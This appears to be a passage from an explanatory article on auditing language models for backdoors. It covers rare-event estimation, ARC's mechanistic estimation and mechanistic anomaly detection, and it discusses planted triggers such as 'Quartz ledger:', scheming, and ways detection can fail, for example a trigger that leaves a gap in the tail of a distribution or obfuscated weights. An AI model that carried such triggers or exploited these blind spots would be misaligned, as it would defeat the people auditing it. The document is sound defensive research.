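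Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution on which the behaviour is more common, then corrects for the change. Each occurrence counts for

(input's original probability) / (input's new probability)

Importance sampling estimates how often a behaviour occurs by drawing new inputs on which it is more common, then giving each occurrence less weight to compensate. If the behaviour occurs once in a billion original inputs and once in a hundred new ones, each occurrence counts for one ten-millionth, so the average is still one in a billion. One version used gradients to make tokens that favour the behaviour more common, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, with steps borrowed from GCG, the gradient-based search that Hughes and colleagues also tried. Importance sampling still needs an example, because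 it estimates zero if the search finds no input that produces the behaviour.

Activation extrapolation estimates how often a rare behaviour occurs without needing an example of it. The simplest version records how far the target token's logit falls below the highest one, fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to these gaps, and calculates how often the gap would be zero. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of them that would produce the target token. Combining the parts this way is valid only if they are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

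Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD, and QLD beat the Gaussian fit, which was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Wu and Hilton still wanted methods that need no example, because one is sometimes too hard to find. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the hash as random still gives an estimate of that output's probability.

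The ranking also depended on an adjustment that Wu and Hilton made to each method's estimates, partly to remove zeros. The adjustment used the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods on the same tokens without it. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest ones.

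Their own method reaches a rare event in stages. For example, nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give a combined probability of one in a billion. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, varies them, and raises the threshold. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, the method beat QLD on two of the three models and tied on the other. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone looking for a backdoor should probably prefer the second scoring, since an estimate of zero would make a dangerous model look safe.

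### Right about the average, wrong about the tail

An example shows why a Gaussian fit does so badly. Suppose a quantity X inside a model follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that a trigger sets it to 20 on one input in a million. The model misbehaves whenever X is above 10.

A Gaussian with the correct mean (0.00002) and standard deviation (1.0002) describes ordinary inputs almost perfectly, but it puts the probability of a value above 10 at about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. The true probability is one in a million, more than 10¹⁷ times higher.

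The trigger does affect some averages, as long as they involve high enough powers of X:

| Average of | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.00002 |
| X² | 1 | 1.0004 |
| X³ | 0 | 0.008 |
| X⁴ | 3 | 3.16 |
| X⁶ | 15 | 79 |
| X⁸ | 105 | 25,705 |

Measuring these averages on 65,000 inputs would most likely give only the middle column, because there is a 94% chance that none of the inputs would contain the trigger. Getting the last column requires either a triggered input or a way to calculate the averages from the weights.

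In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Hilton (2025) reports a similar problem with real logits, where a Gaussian that fitted the body of the distribution missed its tails. Parulekar and Liu used a distribution with heavier tails. In their tuning runs, using a Gaussian instead typically gave a loss about five times higher. But they trace some of their method's worst underestimates to tails that still didn't fit.

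A heavier tail helps when extreme values become gradually rarer, but a backdoor can leave a gap between ordinary and triggered values. In the example, almost every ordinary value is below 5 and every triggered value is 20, so no smooth curve fitted to the ordinary values would predict a cluster at 20. QLD would have the same problem with "Quartz ledger:" if the backdoor's signal appears only when the whole phrase is present, because none of the parts it recombines would contain that signal.

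### Calculating from the weights

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help estimate the probability of rare behaviour. Suppose a bad output requires three independent conditions, each true for one input in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each one separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

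ARC conjectures, in its "matching sampling principle", that every type of network has an estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, if the estimator is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be as long as the network and make no sense to a person, because an algorithm reads it. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring short explanations, though their length is still limited.

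The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that the network behaves the same on untested inputs as on tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would estimate an average output of 1. A mechanistic estimator whose explanation suggests an average of 0 would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps 0 as its estimate for the rest. By the same rule, a million harmless answers would not count as evidence that the next one is harmless, which is appropriate when the network may have a trigger.

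The most advanced result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks made only of MLP layers, with inputs drawn from a Gaussian. Their method starts from the input distribution and uses the weights to calculate an approximate distribution of activations at each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, statistics related to the averages in the table. The first two orders give the means and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

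The method's advantage was largest for rare events. The researchers estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeded 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability near one in 570,000, the relative error was under 30%. The method beat the alternatives until the probability was close to one in 57 million. In this range, sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than always guessing zero.

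So it is possible to estimate the probability of an event accurately without seeing it, at least in a random network. But a random network has no planted backdoor. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method tracks only the lowest-order departures from a Gaussian, while particular higher-order ones can matter much more in a trained network. This limitation could be serious, because the rare-event test used cumulants only up to the third order, and the table shows that the trigger in the example changes the average of X³ by only 0.008.

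The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which higher-order departures to track, and updating that advice at every training step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of ARC's researchers, adds that watching the training may be necessary anyway, because obfuscation could hide the structure from anyone who sees only the finished weights. An outside auditor without access to the training would then be at a disadvantage.

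The advice has limited space, so what a short explanation leaves out matters here too. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that the explanation must reliably include scheming (a model's hidden pursuit of its own aims), even though scheming neither improves the model's performance nor makes the explanation simpler, while leaving out the countless other details that don't affect performance. The post's author did not see how to do both. In a later comment, someone at ARC says the organisation had much clearer answers to most of these questions by 2026.

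Progress on trained networks is still limited. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. It has since launched a public contest to improve its estimates, but again for random networks. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

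### The trigger still has to be possible

Every estimate is for a particular distribution of inputs, so coverage matters here too. The distribution must give the trigger some probability, but the investigator doesn't have to produce the trigger itself. Hilton gives the example of a model that misbehaves once it believes the year is 2032. Fake newspaper articles might not fool it, because they could name the wrong president. If the investigator randomises the president's name and other doubtful details, only one combination has to be convincing.

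A suitable distribution for "Quartz ledger:" is easy to define by putting four random tokens before each question. The trigger then has a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, far below any in these experiments. Ordinary mistakes would also far outnumber triggered ones, since the model certainly gets more than one answer in six billion billion wrong for other reasons. Wu and Hilton accept that a bad output would have to be defined so strictly that a model could never produce one by accident. This rules out looking for a backdoor that only makes the model name the wrong city.

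*Low Probability Estimation*, a critical post by a former ARC researcher, repeats a harder example from Christiano. In it, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factorise yet. Any input distribution that people can construct today gives the correct factors an astronomically low probability, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of misbehaviour would be too small to notice.

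The post also questions the assumption of independence. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of misbehaviour is 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times as high. The true probability depends on how people write, and the weights may contain no information about that. ARC's position is that an estimate needs to be only as good as the model's knowledge, but the post's author spent a year there without finding out exactly what this means. The author is more hopeful about using rough estimates in training. An attacker would look for distributions where the estimated probability of misbehaviour is high, and the developer would train the model to lower it, so the estimate would not have to be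 accurate.

### Raising an alarm when the explanation fails

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require guessing the trigger, because it checks real prompts as they arrive. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the researcher Mark Xu, describes the method's aim as detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that contains a diamond. Usually it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it might make the same prediction for a different reason, which is that a thief will tamper with the cameras.

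An investigator would first collect data on which the model's behaviour is trustworthy, then find an explanation of that behaviour. For each new input, the investigator would check whether the same explanation accounts for the model's output, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

In Gaperon, for instance, an explanation based on clean data might attribute French output to either a user's request or text that was already in French. When the Latin trigger makes the model continue an English prompt in French, neither cause is present, so the system raises an alarm even though French output also occurs in the clean data.

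As in activation-matched finetuning, the alarm depends on leaving the trigger out, so the trusted data should contain no triggered examples. If it contains a few poisoned examples anyway, a simplicity criterion could help. A mechanism that runs only a few dozen times may not improve the explanation enough to justify the complexity it adds, so the explanation would leave it out and the alarm would still work. But the explanation would also leave out harmless mechanisms that are just as rare, and each of those could cause false alarms.

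Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a simpler version of the idea on language models with planted quirks. They trained detectors to flag test inputs on which a model's internal features differed substantially from those in training, and tried many combinations of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal and anomalous inputs well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. They conclude that the technique may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

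A detector for rare triggers needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and a detector catches 99% of triggered prompts but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every correct alarm. To get one false alarm per correct alarm, it could wrongly flag only about one ordinary prompt in a million. An experiment with a few thousand ordinary prompts is too small to measure a rate that low.

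### Is it only detecting new inputs?

One objection is that harmless new inputs also fall outside an explanation of old ones. People ask about recent events, invent file formats and mix languages in ways that no trusted dataset includes. A system that flags every new kind of input would mostly flag harmless ones.

In reply, awestover stresses in *MAD Agenda* that mechanistic anomaly detection differs from detecting inputs that are unlike the training data. An alarm should mean that the output has a different cause from outputs on the trusted data. Suppose the trusted data contain questions about the capitals of 100 countries, but not Bhutan. If the explanation is that the model recalls the capital of whichever country the question names, it also covers the answer "Thimphu" for Bhutan, even though that question is new. It doesn't cover the answer "Quito" when "Quartz ledger:" comes before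 a question about Peru's capital, because the model didn't get that answer by recalling Peru's capital.

The reply works only if the explanation is general enough. A list of the 100 questions and their answers would fit the trusted data perfectly but still raise an alarm for Bhutan. The rule about recalling capitals is shorter and covers more harmless questions, so preferring simplicity should reduce false alarms here. But an explanation can also be too general. "The model writes whatever its weights compute" is very short and covers every possible output, so it would never raise an alarm. "The model either recalls the capital or repeats the user's suggestion" would also miss the backdoor, unless the explanation specified when the model does each.

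Nobody has made this distinction precise. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the hope sensible when stated informally, but says nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for it. Its author cannot say how the method would work, and ARC has mostly put the method aside while it studies why models perform well. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an earlier post by the former ARC researcher, ARC originally chose this task and low-probability estimation partly to define what counts as a good enough explanation of a model.

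Experiments could test whether a detector can distinguish a new cause from mere novelty. Researchers could build the detector from clean prompts, then give it familiar prompts, harmless prompts on unfamiliar subjects, and familiar prompts with a trigger added. If it flags the unfamiliar subjects as often as the triggers, it is only detecting novelty.
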